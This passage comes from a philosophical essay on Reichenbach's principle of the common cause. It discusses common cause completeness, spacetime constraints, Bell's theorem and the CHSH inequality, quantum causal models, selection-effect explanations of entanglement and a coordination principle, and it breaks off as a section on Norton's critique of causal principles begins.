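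San Pedro considers it a fair criticism that the added events may have no physical meaning, though he thinks defenders can answer it. Even for Sober's sea levels and bread prices, the theorem supplies an event that occurs in exactly the years when both are high, but this does not show that they have a common cause. In *The Principle of Common Cause*, a review of a book by Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó, Forster (2014) objects that the four conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary for being a common cause. The stamp supports his claim that they are not sufficient. He thinks theorems about events that meet the conditions are sound mathematics, but that we learn little about causes from them.

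### Spaces that contain all their common causes

An added event may be correlated with others, so explaining one correlation can create new ones. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues left open whether this process could be completed. A space is common cause complete if every correlated pair of events in it has a common cause that is also in the space and differs from both events.

Whether a space is complete depends on its atoms, which are events with positive probability that have no part with a smaller positive probability. The six faces of a die are atoms. A spinner that can stop anywhere on a circle has none, because every arc contains a smaller one. Gyenis and Rédei proved in 2011 that a classical probability space with at least one correlation is complete exactly when it has at most one atom. Kitajima and Rédei extended the result to quantum theory in *Characterizing common cause closedness of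 quantum probability theories* (2015).

A die shows how atoms get in the way. Let B be rolling a one and A rolling a one or a two. They are correlated, because both occur with probability 1/6, whereas independence would give 1/3 × 1/6. A common cause C must make B more probable, so B must be possible given C. Since B implies A, screening off requires that

p(B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C),

so C must make A certain. C therefore includes the one and nothing except the one and the two, which means that it is either B or A again. If we could distinguish two ways of rolling a two, however, C could consist of the one and just one of those ways, and it would meet all four conditions.

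In a space without atoms, we can always make such distinctions, because every event has parts of every smaller probability. For the troupe, such a space would already contain a part of "both ill" with probability 0.060. Marczyk and Wroński (2011) used this in *Completion of the Causal Completability Problem* to settle the open question. They paired each outcome of a space with a random number between 0 and 1. The resulting space has no atoms, so every classical space fits inside a complete one.

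Completeness in this sense is too strong a requirement, since rolling a one logically implies rolling a one or a two, and that correlation needs no cause to explain it. If we require common causes only for logically independent events, the only complete finite space is one with five equally likely outcomes. For example, let A contain outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and B outcomes 2, 3 and 4. A and B occur together with probability 0.4, instead of the 0.36 that independence would give. Outcome 2 meets the four conditions because it makes A and B certain, while among the other four outcomes A and B each have probability 1/2 and occur together with probability 1/4. But outcome 2 is only one of the ways in which A and B can occur together, so we would not normally call it their cause.

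Marczyk and Wroński conclude that explanations in Reichenbach's style are "surprisingly easy to come by", and they doubt that his conditions give a relevant account of causation. Kitajima and Rédei are more hopeful. They think a well-confirmed theory that uses a complete space is good evidence for the principle, because the theory can explain all its own correlations. This evidence seems weak, though, because a single continuous quantity can be enough to make a classical space complete, and the "causes" in such a space may be arbitrary parts of the events they are supposed to explain.

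### What a refutation would need

Rédei (2005), in *Common Cause Principle*, points out that the principle claims only that a common cause exists, not that it is among the events somebody has listed. A failed search can't refute such a claim, as Popper had argued about universal causation. The 1999 theorem also rules out refuting the principle by proving from a correlation that no event could meet the four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle, stated only in terms of those conditions, is not falsifiable.

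Critics must therefore require more of a common cause than the four conditions. According to Hofer-Szabó and colleagues, the added requirement can't just concern the probability of C and the probabilities of A and B with and without it, because the theorem holds for every set of values that the four conditions allow. A critic could require C to be present on half of all nights, which is impossible for the troupe, but would have no reason to. Useful requirements concern where and when C occurs relative to other events, or what else it explains.

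The most obvious requirement is that C come before its effects. This rules out the clerk's stamp, but not the artificial grouping of past states that screens off every correlation in a deterministic world.

A stricter demand also restricts where C can be located. Since no influence travels faster than light, only part of the past could have affected a given event. Rédei and San Pedro (2012), in *Distinguishing causality principles*, compare two versions of this demand. The stronger version requires the common cause to lie in the mutual past, the region from which something could have affected both events. The weaker version allows it anywhere in the joint past, the region from which something could have affected at least one of them, but not in the regions where the events themselves occur. Even the weaker version excludes the variable that records whether A and B happened.

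In 2005 Joe Henson argued that the joint-past and mutual-past versions of the principle are equivalent, which is surprising because the joint past is usually much larger than the mutual past. His argument enlarges the region where A occurs to include everything that could have affected A but not B, and does the same for B. The only part of the joint past outside the enlarged regions is then the mutual past, so a common cause in one is a common cause in the other. Rédei and San Pedro reply that the enlarged regions may stretch back in time without limit. If the principle covers only events in finite regions, Henson's argument fails, and they suspect that the two versions then differ.

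Both versions are easy to satisfy for everyday correlations. Light crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so yesterday's price of bread in Britain lies in the past of today's sea level in Venice. The restriction matters when two events are far apart and almost simultaneous, as in some experiments in quantum physics.

### One cause for several correlations

A critic can also demand that a single event be the common cause of more than one correlation. Suppose two cafés near the theatre are each full on 60% of nights, and both are full on 50% of nights, rather than the 36% expected if they were independent. By the formula for p(C), a common cause of this correlation must be present on between 47% and 72% of nights. A common cause of the actors' illnesses can be present on at most 40% of nights. So no event can be a common cause of both correlations, in this space or any larger one, although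 each correlation can have its own common cause.

This doesn't undermine Reichenbach's principle. Bad food may explain the illnesses, and market days may explain the crowds, but we have no reason to expect one event to explain both. A variable with more than two values could still explain both. If market days don't affect the actors and the food doesn't affect the cafés, a variable that records both whether the food was tainted and whether there was a market screens off both correlations.

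The demand that several correlations share a single common cause is more reasonable when they come from the same pair of objects. The best-known arguments that quantum correlations have no common causes rely on this demand, and Hofer-Szabó and colleagues object that Reichenbach's definition doesn't justify it. They proved that each correlation in a quantum probability space can have its own common cause in a larger space.

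### Systems of common causes

Many causes are not simply present or absent. Hofer-Szabó and Rédei extended Reichenbach's definition to what they called common cause systems. Such a system divides all the outcomes into groups, and A and B are independent within each group. In addition, of any two groups, the one in which A is more probable must also be the one in which B is more probable:

[p(A | Cᵢ) − p(A | Cⱼ)] × [p(B | Cᵢ) − p(B | Cⱼ)] > 0.

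This last condition excludes the variable that records who was ill, because A is more probable on nights when only she was ill than on nights when only he was, while the reverse is true of B.

The troupe's record also fits a system of three groups. Suppose the food is badly tainted on 7% of nights and slightly tainted on about 4.7%, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.9 on the bad nights, 0.4 on the slightly bad ones and 0.1 on all others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights and both are ill on 7.3%, exactly as before. In 2006 Hofer-Szabó and Rédei claimed that, unless the correlation is perfect, for any finite number of groups a suitable extension contains a system with that many, so the correlation doesn't determine how many values its cause has.

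Mazzola and Evans (2017), in *Do Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems of Arbitrary Finite Size Exist?*, found a gap in the proof. Its equations require only that the correlations within the groups average out to zero. In their example, the correlation is −1/24 in one half of the cases and +1/24 in the other, so the average is zero although neither half screens off A from B. They offer a new proof. The gap does not seem serious, because the larger space can be built so that A and B are independent within each group and the totals still agree with the record.

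### Correlations that nobody finds surprising

Reichenbach counted any positive correlation between causally unconnected events as an improbable coincidence. In *Generalised Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems*, Mazzola (2017) argues instead that a correlation calls for a common cause only if it is stronger than we had reason to expect. The common cause must then reduce the correlation to the expected level, which need not be zero.

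In his example, researchers find a much stronger link between postgraduate degrees and high incomes than earlier studies did. Some link is expected because education raises earnings, but if the sample came from a wealthy area, family wealth might have increased both. Suppose half the people in a sample come from wealthy families. Of these, 60% have a postgraduate degree, 70% have a high income and 47% have both. Among the rest, the figures are 20%, 30% and 11%. In each group, the proportion with both is 0.05 higher than it would be if degrees and incomes were independent, which we may suppose is the expected amount. In the whole sample the difference is 0.09, and family wealth accounts for the additional 0.04.

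This removes several counterexamples. We expect the weights of the two pieces of a broken brick to add up to its original weight, and a dart that hits a small region to hit any larger region around it, so neither correlation needs a common cause. But expectations may come from theory, logic or what Mazzola calls "entrenched prior beliefs". The managers of Cartwright's factory have always seen the pollutant appear with the chemical. If that is enough to make the correlation expected, they need not look for its cause, although it has one. Mazzola's version therefore works better as advice on when to look for a common cause than as a claim about which correlations have one. The 1999 theorem also does not protect his version from refutation, since he shows that some unexpectedly strong correlations have no common cause system of his kind.

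### Three events at a time

Reichenbach's principle applies to pairs of events, but three events can be dependent even when every pair is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the three events are that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two match. Each event has probability 1/2, and any two occur together with probability 1/4, so every pair is independent. But all three also occur together with probability 1/4, not the 1/8 that independence would give. Cut the Knot's *Mutually (Jointly) Independent Events* credits examples of this sort to the mathematician S. N. Bernstein.

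One could object that matching is a fact about the two coins and not a distinct event. An example adapted from Forster avoids this objection. A hidden machine tosses both coins and controls two lights. The left light is green if the second coin lands heads and red otherwise. The right light matches the left if the first coin lands heads and differs if it lands tails. The lights' colours are independent even though the second coin affects both, so a common cause need not produce a correlation. Suppose we also add a bell that rings when the first coin lands heads. The bell and the two lights are separate things, and any two of them are independent. But anyone who watches all three will notice that the number of green lights plus the number of rings is always odd.

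This pattern needs an explanation, but Reichenbach's principle doesn't apply because no two of the events are correlated. The natural extension is to require a cause that makes all three events independent of one another. Such a cause must determine each event, because if the bell could either ring or not, given the cause, independently of the lights, the total would sometimes be even. The cause therefore needs at least four values, one for each result of the two tosses, so Reichenbach's single event C isn't enough. The causal Markov condition already covers this case, since it implies that causally unconnected variables are jointly independent, not just pairwise. Uffink argues that the only reasonable extension of Reichenbach's principle to more than two events conflicts with Horwich's attempt to explain the principle by a chaotic early universe.

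### Does this make the principle a rule?

If no correlation can count against the bare principle, believing it doesn't change which correlations we expect. The belief may still affect what we do, because someone who holds it will keep looking for common causes. This seems to favour reading the principle as a rule for inquiry. San Pedro thinks the 1999 theorem gives the principle good methodological support, provided we already assume that common causes exist and meet the four conditions. The theorem does at least imply that a correlation alone can never show the search to be hopeless.

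But an irrefutable claim can still be true or false, as with universal causation. Either something made the two actors ill together more often than chance would, or nothing did. The Stanford Encyclopedia also warns that being able to add a common cause on paper does not show that one exists. Once a critic adds requirements about place or shared causes, a theory or an experiment may be able to contradict the principle. In that form it is a statement, and anyone who wants to keep it as a rule must decide whether to go on looking for common causes if the statement proves false.

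The rule also needs more than the four conditions, because the clerk's stamp meets them without making the actors ill. A theatre manager who wants healthy actors needs to know to improve the food rather than reduce the number of stamps.

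## Entangled particles and the revision of the principle, 1964 to 2026

A hidden common cause can explain any single correlation, but sometimes no common cause can explain a whole set of correlations between the same two objects. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that quantum theory predicts such a set, and experiments have since confirmed the predictions. Defenders of Reichenbach's principle must therefore revise it or give up some other belief about causes.

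### Two distant measurements

A source produces pairs of particles in an entangled state, which describes the two particles jointly without giving either a complete state of its own. One particle goes to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice and Bob each have a device with two settings, 0 and 1, and choose one at random just before their particle arrives. Each device then shows either + or −. The laboratories are so far apart that light could not carry Alice's setting or result to Bob before he gets his own result, or vice versa. According to special relativity, neither measurement can therefore affect the other.

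Each person's results look like tosses of a fair coin. But for a suitable entangled state, quantum theory predicts that the two results agree with probability cos²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between Alice and Bob's measurement directions. If they measure in the same direction, their results always agree. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued from correlations of this kind that the particles must already have the relevant properties when they leave the source. Erwin Schrödinger agreed that a measurement could not affect a distant particle directly, since "that would be magic". The proof about perfect correlations leads to the same conclusion as Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's argument, because if two results always agree, a common cause that screens them off must determine both.

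If Alice and Bob only measured in the same direction, this would be a good explanation, because the source could give both particles the same instructions. The difficulty appears when the directions differ. Suppose Alice's settings are 0° and 90° and Bob's are 45° and −45°. The angle between them is then 45° for three combinations of settings and 135° for the fourth. The table shows how often quantum theory predicts that their results agree.

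| | Bob chooses 0 (45°) | Bob chooses 1 (−45°) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses 0 (0°) | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Alice chooses 1 (90°) | 85.4% | 14.6% |

### Why no shared common cause gives these numbers

Let C₀₁ be the probability that the results agree minus the probability that they disagree when Alice chooses 0 and Bob chooses 1, and define C₀₀, C₁₀ and C₁₁ in the same way. Now consider the sum

S = C₀₀ + C₀₁ + C₁₀ − C₁₁.

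In the table, the first three terms are 0.707 and C₁₁ is −0.707, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt proved in 1969 that S can't exceed 2 under certain assumptions, a result called the CHSH inequality. Bell's original proof used pairs whose results are always opposite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* explains. No real equipment produces such perfect correlations, and the CHSH inequality doesn't require them.

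Suppose a common cause, λ, screens off the two results from each other at every combination of settings. Let + count as 1 and − as −1. For a given value of λ, let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's average results at her two settings, and let b₀ and b₁ be Bob's.

1. By locality, Alice's averages do not depend on Bob's setting, nor his on hers. These four numbers, each between −1 and 1, therefore cover all four combinations.
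2. The product of the two results is 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so each C is the average of this product. By screening off, the average of the product is the product of the averages. For example, C₀₁ = a₀b₁.
3. For this value of λ, S is therefore a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).
4. This is at most |b₀ + b₁| + |b₀ − b₁|, which equals twice the larger of |b₀| and |b₁|. So S is at most 2.
5. If the settings are independent of λ, the values of λ occur in the same proportions at every combination of settings. The overall S is then an average of numbers that are at most 2, so it is also at most 2.

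A pair of particles that leaves the source with instructions can follow the pattern in the table (the results agree except when both settings are 1) for at most three of the four combinations of settings. Its average success rate is therefore at most 75%, but quantum theory predicts 85.4%.

Experimenters have measured values of S above 2 many times. In 2015 a team in Delft obtained 2.42 with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. Two other teams published tests with photons that year, and all three experiments closed the main loopholes in earlier ones.

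Cavalcanti and Lal (2013), in *On modifications of Reichenbach's principle of common cause in light of Bell's theorem*, point out that Reichenbach came close to this subject. In 1944 he argued that any theory describing a physical system more completely than quantum theory will contain "causal anomalies". But he was considering single systems rather than distant pairs, and does not seem to have realised that quantum theory would threaten his common cause principle.

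### What each response gives up

Cavalcanti and Lal divide the principle much as Allen and colleagues do, into a qualitative and a quantitative part. They add relativity and the law of total probability, which says that the overall probability of a result is the average of its probabilities over the values of the cause. They also note that the proof assumes free choice of settings. Beck (2026), in *Bell's theorem*, mentions the further assumption that each measurement has a single result. If the experiments are right, at least one of these assumptions is false.

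| Assumption | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| Every correlation has a causal explanation | van Fraassen |
| A complete common cause screens off its effects | Leifer and Spekkens; Allen and colleagues |
| No influence travels faster than light | Bohm |
| Overall probabilities are averages over the values of the cause | Hofer-Szabó and Vecsernyés |
| The settings are independent of the common cause | Supporters of superdeterminism or of backward causation |
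| Each measurement has a single result | Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation |

David Bohm's theory keeps Reichenbach's whole principle. The particles have definite positions, and a measurement on one instantly affects the other. According to Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, the theory is deterministic, but if people can't use its faster-than-light influences to send signals, they can't predict results any better than quantum theory does. The influence is suspiciously well hidden, since Bob's individual results depend on Alice's setting, but their frequencies are the same whichever setting she chooses.

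Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens proved in 2012 that every classical causal model of these correlations needs such fine-tuning, including models with influences that travel faster than light or backwards in time. The models violate faithfulness in the same way as Hesslow's example of the pill and thrombosis, where two effects cancel exactly. Bohm's supporters can reply that something may enforce the cancellation, as a thermostat does, but they then need to explain what enforces it.

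According to superdeterminism, the settings are not independent of λ, because some earlier event influenced both. This is logically possible, but a drug company could use the same excuse to dismiss any randomised trial that went badly, by saying that something in the distant past may have affected both the coin tosses and the patients' health. A defender would have to explain why such common causes occur in particle experiments but not in drug trials. Backward causation avoids this problem, because on that account Alice and Bob choose freely and their choices affect the particles at the source.

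### A separate cause for each correlation

The proof also assumes that one common cause explains all four correlations. If each correlation may have its own common cause, the conclusion depends on how strictly we interpret locality and the independence of the settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of each condition.

Surface locality requires that the probability of Alice's result not depend on Bob's setting, which experimenters can check from their records. Hidden locality requires the same when the supposed common cause has occurred. The weak no-conspiracy condition requires the choice of a measurement direction to be independent of the common cause for the correlation in that direction. The strong condition requires every combination of settings to be independent of every combination of the common causes.

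Explanations with separate common causes can satisfy both surface locality and the weak no-conspiracy condition, but none can satisfy both hidden locality and the strong no-conspiracy condition. The strong condition is stricter because a choice can be independent of each cause but not of their combination, just as whether two fair coins match is independent of how either one lands but not of how both land.

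Nobody can test hidden locality or the strong condition without observing the common causes. The Stanford entry correctly concludes that the experiments are not strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach's principle, but this gives the principle little support. A correlation between the experimenters' settings and a combination of hidden causes would be a conspiracy much like the one superdeterminism supposes.

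Hovhannisyan, Weigert and Allahverdyan (2026), in *Common causes for quantum identical particles*, agree that Bell's result rules out a general common cause but not every common cause. Alice can't measure the same particle in two directions at once, so the four correlations come from different pairs. But they find a new difficulty, even for a single measurement, when the particles are identical, such as two electrons. Since quantum theory treats identical particles symmetrically, it seems natural to require that a common cause affect both in the same way.

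Suppose one particle is always found to be "up" and the other "down". If a symmetric cause gives each particle the probability q of being up, the probability that both are up or both are down is q² + (1 − q)². This is at least 1/2, but it should be 0. The cause must therefore give the particles different probabilities of being up, so they are distinguishable at some hidden level. Hovhannisyan and colleagues also try to describe the results without labelling the particles. The only variables that then screen off all the correlations are those that record the results, like the trivial variable for the theatre troupe. But if separate detectors identify the particles by their location, the correlations between their spins can have ordinary common causes.

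### Common causes in quantum field theory

Quantum field theory combines quantum theory with special relativity and assigns each measurable quantity to a region of space and time. It predicts correlations between many pairs of regions that can't influence each other. In 1997 Rédei asked whether the theory contains common causes of these correlations.

Because the probability spaces of algebraic quantum field theory have no atoms, there are always events that meet Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause. But those events may not lie where they could have affected both of the correlated events. Rédei and Stephen Summers proved in 2002 that each correlation has a common cause somewhere in the combined pasts of the two events, which include places that could have affected only one of them. It is still unknown whether there is always one in the past that the two events share. According to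 the Stanford entry, the standard axioms may be too weak to settle this. Proving that they are would require one model of the axioms in which such causes always exist and another in which they don't always exist, and constructing any model is extremely difficult.

The 2002 result does not conflict with Bell's theorem, because each correlation may have its own cause. But the result is weaker than Reichenbach's idea, which requires a cause in the mutual past, where it could affect both events. The result allows a cause in the joint past, which may combine something that could affect only the first event with something that could affect only the second, as in Arntzenius's reply about sea levels and bread prices.

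Physicists also study simplified versions of the theory that replace continuous space with a grid of points. In these versions the probability spaces have atoms, as a die's does, and some correlations have no common cause of the usual kind. According to *Noncommuting common causes revisited* (Hofer-Szabó and Szalay, 2024), this led Hofer-Szabó and Péter Vecsernyés to allow a new kind of common cause.

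### Causes that do not commute

In quantum theory, two measurements commute if their order makes no difference. The usual definition of a quantum common cause requires the cause C to commute with the correlated events A and B. Hofer-Szabó and Vecsernyés dropped this requirement in work from 2011 onwards, which allowed them to find a common cause for every correlation in their grid model. They also found a single common cause, in the shared past of the two measurements, for a set of correlations that violates a Bell inequality.

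This is possible because the law of total probability can fail for causes that do not commute with their effects. When smoking explains the correlation between yellow fingers and lung cancer, the overall cancer rate must be the average of the rates among smokers and non-smokers, weighted by the size of each group. The fifth step of the proof depends on such an average. Hofer-Szabó and Vecsernyés's causes screen off the correlations but need not reproduce them by averaging.

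Cavalcanti and Lal object that these causes explain nothing, because a cause must be something that actually happened, and the law of total probability holds for actual events. They also prove that the definition is easy to satisfy, because any complete set of mutually exclusive states in which the two particles are not entangled counts as a common cause of every correlation between them, whatever their real state is. They compare this to explaining outbreaks of a rare disease in Australia and Brazil by saying that the two outbreaks could have been unrelated.

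Hofer-Szabó and Szalay answer that classical correlations also have trivial screeners, such as the variable that records which outcome occurred, and nobody concludes from this that classical common causes are meaningless. They construct other examples that are not trivial in this way, some of which satisfy the law of total probability. They also show that a common cause C of a perfect correlation need not determine the results if it does not commute with them. The classical proof that it must assumes that two results that always agree still agree when C occurs. But testing for a non-commuting C can disturb the particles, and the results may then differ.

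The last point bears on a dispute between the philosopher Tim Maudlin and the physicist Reinhard Werner. Maudlin holds that Bell's proof assumes only locality, so the experiments refute locality. Werner holds that it also assumes the particles are classical. Hofer-Szabó and Szalay's examples support Werner on one step of the argument, from perfect correlation to determinism. They give less support to the idea of a common cause of all four correlations, because if a single cause screened off the results at every combination of settings and also satisfied the law of total probability for all of them, S could not exceed 2. The objection about explanation therefore still applies to the four correlations taken together, which are the hardest case for the principle.

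### A quantum version of screening off

Allen and colleagues keep the claim that every correlation has a causal explanation but replace the screening condition. Their classical argument for screening off relied on determinism. Quantum theory does not determine the results of measurements, but an isolated quantum system evolves unitarily, which means that its state at one time fixes its state at any other. In the quantum case, they use unitary evolution in place of determinism.

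Suppose that a quantum system A is the complete common cause of two later systems, B and C.

1. If the evolution from A to B and C is not unitary, other systems must have taken part in it. If we include enough of them, the whole evolution is unitary.
2. Because A is the complete common cause, these other systems fall into two groups. One can influence only B, and the other only C.
3. The two groups have no causal connection, so by the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle they are uncorrelated.
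4. The process that leads from A to B and C therefore splits into a process from A to B and a process from A to C.

In symbols, the new condition is

ρ(BC | A) = ρ(B | A) × ρ(C | A).

The quantum condition looks like Reichenbach's, but a matrix ρ that describes a quantum process replaces each conditional probability. If all the systems are classical, it reduces to Reichenbach's condition. Allen (2017), in *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory*, states the quantum condition in four equivalent ways, each generalising a classical definition of independence. Allen and colleagues also extend it to whole graphs, just as the causal Markov condition extends Reichenbach's principle. In these quantum causal models, the variables are quantum systems, and arrows still run from causes to effects.

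In Bell's experiment, A is the pair of particles as it leaves the source. One particle goes to Alice and the other to Bob, and neither laboratory affects the other, so the process splits as the condition requires. The pair is still entangled, so S can reach 2.83. The model includes no faster-than-light influence and no fine-tuning.

Unlike screening off, the new condition leaves the correlation in place. Sorting the weather log by pressure removed the correlation, but sorting the entangled pairs by their complete state doesn't, because every pair is in the same state and the results are still correlated. Cavalcanti and Lal made a similar point about an earlier proposal by Matthew Leifer and Spekkens, in which the processes split but one must add the entangled state to obtain the actual correlations. If the quantum condition holds, nothing apart from A links the two results, but the link within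 A remains.

The argument also depends on the assumption that quantum evolution is fundamentally always unitary. Physicists who believe that measurements collapse quantum states at random reject that assumption. They could adopt the new condition because it is useful, but they would need another justification for it.

### A relation instead of a common cause

The philosophers of physics Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson argued in 2016 that an entangled state can explain a correlation, and that Reichenbach missed this type of explanation. Two entangled particles have a non-separable state, which means that some of their joint properties do not follow from the properties of each particle. A correlation between measurement results can follow directly from these joint properties, which arose from an earlier non-separable state by a process in which nothing acts at a distance. Brown and Timpson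 had in mind the many-worlds interpretation, in which all the possible results of a measurement occur.

Cavalcanti and Lal mention the objection that the entangled state should not be treated as a common cause because the correlation also depends on the measurement settings, which may result from events outside the shared past of the two measurements. But the effects of nearly every common cause also depend on local conditions. Tainted food can be the common cause of illness in several actors even though whether each falls ill also depends on the actor's stomach. The settings raise a special problem only because their joint effect on the results does not divide into one part for Alice's result and another for Bob's. Brown and Timpson accept this and attribute it to the relation between the particles.

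If the earlier state produces the later relation, it seems fair to call the explanation causal. The results then have a common source under both Brown and Timpson's proposal and that of Allen and colleagues. The two proposals differ mainly on whether this source requires a new version of Reichenbach's principle or is an exception to the old one.

Beck argues that the failure of screening off is not a reliable sign of causation. A physicist who measures one particle's spin in one direction and then in another finds the same correlations as Alice and Bob, apart from a change of sign. The entangled particles in Beck's example give opposite results when measured in the same direction, so Alice's measurement shows what Bob's particle would have done in her direction. Beck concludes that the distant experiment only reconstructs the two successive measurements on one particle. But the first measurement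 on a single particle can change its state before the second, and relativity rules out such an influence between Alice and Bob. Beck admits that the argument does not show what local hidden variables would have to be like to produce the quantum results.

### Are the correlations a selection effect?

Price offers a different way to keep the principle. Papineau lists entangled particles and selection on a common effect as two separate exceptions to it. Price thinks entanglement is itself a case of selection, though not necessarily selection on a common effect, so the principle needs no separate exception for quantum theory. Price developed the argument with the physicist Ken Wharton, and it starts from a model without quantum particles.

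Alice and Bb each choose a setting and toss a coin for a result. They send their settings and results to a third person, Charlie, who sorts the runs into four hoppers. The first hopper is for the pattern in the table, in which the results agree except when both settings are 1. Charlie puts a run that fits this pattern into the first hopper with probability 0.427, and a run that doesn't with probability 0.073. Half of all runs fit by chance, so the hopper receives a quarter of the runs, of which 85.4% fit the pattern, and S is 2.83. The other three hoppers have similar patterns, which match the other three standard entangled states, so every run can go into one of the four. Nothing passes between Alice and Bob, and their coins are independent across all the runs, so the correlation comes entirely from the sorting.

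Some real experiments resemble this model. Two sources each produce an entangled pair. One particle from each pair goes to a joint measurement with four possible results, and the other two go to Alice and Bob. Alice's and Bob's results don't show Bell's correlations across all runs, but they do within each group of runs that share a joint measurement result, even though their particles never interacted. If the joint measurement comes last, standard quantum theory describes its result as a common effect of what happened in Alice's and Bob's laboratories, and the correlation is ordinary selection bias. The statistics are the same if the joint measurement comes first.

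In the usual experiment, an experimenter chooses which entangled state a single source produces. Price and Wharton (2025), in *Taming Entanglement*, imagine a source that produces the four standard states at random and equally often. The results would show no Bell correlations overall. Choosing one state in advance amounts to selecting a quarter of the imagined runs. They think the equal mixture is the natural starting point because the four results of the joint measurement are equally likely. In a universe without a low-entropy beginning, past and future would not differ, so they expect the four initial states to be equally likely as well.

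Price and Wharton recognise one important difference between the two kinds of selection. Suppose a college admits students who are either clever or athletic. If a clever student who can't catch a ball had been less clever, she would have been no more athletic and wouldn't have been admitted. Charlie's hopper is similar, since a run with a different result might have gone elsewhere. But if the experimenter prepares only one state, the run can't go elsewhere. When Alice and Bob measure in the same direction and both get +, we can say that if Alice had got −, Bob would have got − too. On Price and Wharton's account, ordinary control over how an experiment begins makes the correlations robust in this way.

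This shows that one can represent the correlations as effects of selection. It doesn't follow that they need no cause, because one can represent almost any correlation this way. If one adds about three imaginary nights for every two in the theatre troupe's record, and on the imaginary nights the actors fall ill just as often but never together, their illnesses are independent in the enlarged record. The real nights are a selection from that record, but tainted food can still explain why the actors fall ill together. Using the example of a factory that mints two kinds of coin, Price similarly concedes that selection removes the need for a causal explanation without showing that there is none.

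Price can reply that the equal mixture of entangled states is natural, whereas the imaginary nights are not. But even if the mixture is natural, Charlie differs from the source because he knows both settings and both results before sorting the runs. In the usual experiment, the source produces its state before Alice and Bob choose their settings, so it could sort the runs as Charlie does only if their later choices and results affected it. Price and Wharton do not offer a mechanism for their proposal, but they suggest that one would probably involve some kind of backward causation.

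They also admit they can't explain why this kind of selection seems to occur only in the quantum world, and that some forms of entanglement don't yet fit the account. The proposal is therefore most convincing where a joint measurement actually sorts the runs afterwards. For the usual experiment, it gives a new description of the correlations, which might lead to an explanation.

Price uses the proposal to separate two ideas that Bell combined in 1990. The first is that causes act nearby and never faster than light. The second is that the shared past screens off distant results from each other. The experiments refute the second idea, but the first can still hold if selection can produce correlations without causes. It also holds in Allen and colleagues' models, which provide a common cause that does not screen off the results from each other.

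### When everyone agrees

Reichenbach's principle is also too weak for groups. If four parties' results are correlated, it implies at most that each pair is causally connected, not that one cause affects all four. *Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory* (Centeno, Coquet and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the coordination principle, under which several parties must all share a common cause if they always produce the same result and that result is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

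The principle applies to perfect agreement, but not to every pattern among several variables. In the example adapted from Forster, the bell and the two lights follow a strict joint rule, although neither coin affects all three. Two separate coins could not produce three random results that always agreed.

It is not obvious that quantum theory obeys the principle. Suppose there are four parties. Any three may receive particles from a common source, and the particles may interact on the way, but no source reaches all four. To show that the parties can't always agree, Centeno and colleagues imagine rearranging the network and adding copies of some sources.

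1. In the new arrangement, A and B have the same sources and connections as before, so they still always agree. The same is true of B and C, and of C and D.
2. If agreement carries over from each pair to the next, A and D also always agree.
3. But A and D no longer share any source, so they are independent and agree only half the time.

In the second step, the four measurements could not all be carried out together in the new arrangement, because some of them would require the same particle to take part in two different processes. Centeno and colleagues therefore compare the mathematical operations that represent the results. Let Π_A and Π_B stand for the result 0 at A and at B, and φ for the state of all the sources. Each result has probability 1/2, and since A and B always agree, both are 0 with probability 1/2. The squared length of Π_Aφ − Π_Bφ is then 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so Π_A and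 Π_B have the same effect on φ. The same holds for B and C and for C and D, and therefore for A and D. A and D must then both be 0 with probability 1/2, but because they are independent, that probability must be 1/4. This contradiction proves that perfect agreement needs a common cause. Centeno, Coquet and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to any number of parties in *A missing causal principle*.

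Real equipment never produces perfect agreement, so they also derive an inequality for four parties. If ⟨AB⟩ is the probability that A and B agree minus the probability that they disagree, and all results are equally likely to be 0 or 1, then without a common cause

⟨AB⟩ + ⟨BC⟩ + ⟨CD⟩ ≤ 3√3/2 ≈ 2.598.

Perfect agreement would give 3. If each of these three pairs agrees more than about 93.3% of the time, either all four parties share a common cause or quantum theory does not describe the experiment.

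The coordination principle does not follow from causal assumptions alone. Centeno and colleagues construct an imaginary theory in which four parties agree perfectly without a cause they all share, even though nobody can send signals outside the causal order and parties without a common cause are always independent. The principle is therefore a theorem about quantum theory, and anyone who wants it to hold in every reasonable theory must add it as an assumption. Nobody has yet found a general principle that limits how closely such parties could agree in theories other than quantum theory.

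Another version requires the common cause to be quantum. In the four-particle state named after Daniel Greenberger, Horne and Anton Zeilinger, measurements in one direction all agree, and measurements in other directions show entanglement. Centeno and colleagues prove that four parties can't produce this state without a quantum source that affects all of them, even if they share unlimited classical random numbers. A test requires that random noise make up less than about 6% of the mixture, and some laboratories can already make the state that accurately. But existing experiments with four photons keep only the runs in which every party detects a photon, and this selection could depend on the measurements. A proper test needs a source that signals when it has produced the state, independently of the later results. So far, experimenters have built such sources only for three parties.

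## Fact about the world or rule of inquiry? The debate from 2003 to 2026

Experiments on entangled particles forced defenders of Reichenbach's principle to revise or restrict it, much as quantum theory had earlier forced defenders of universal causation to give up determinism. In *Causation as Folk Science* (2003), Norton argued that every causal principle with factual content has had to be revised in a similar way. Most replies tie Reichenbach's principle to a particular theory of causation or to particular kinds of system.

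### A dilemma for causal principles

Norton criticizes causal fundamentalism, the view that cause and effect govern nature and that each science finds the particular forms they take in its field. Either this view restricts what a science can assert about the world, or it doesn't.

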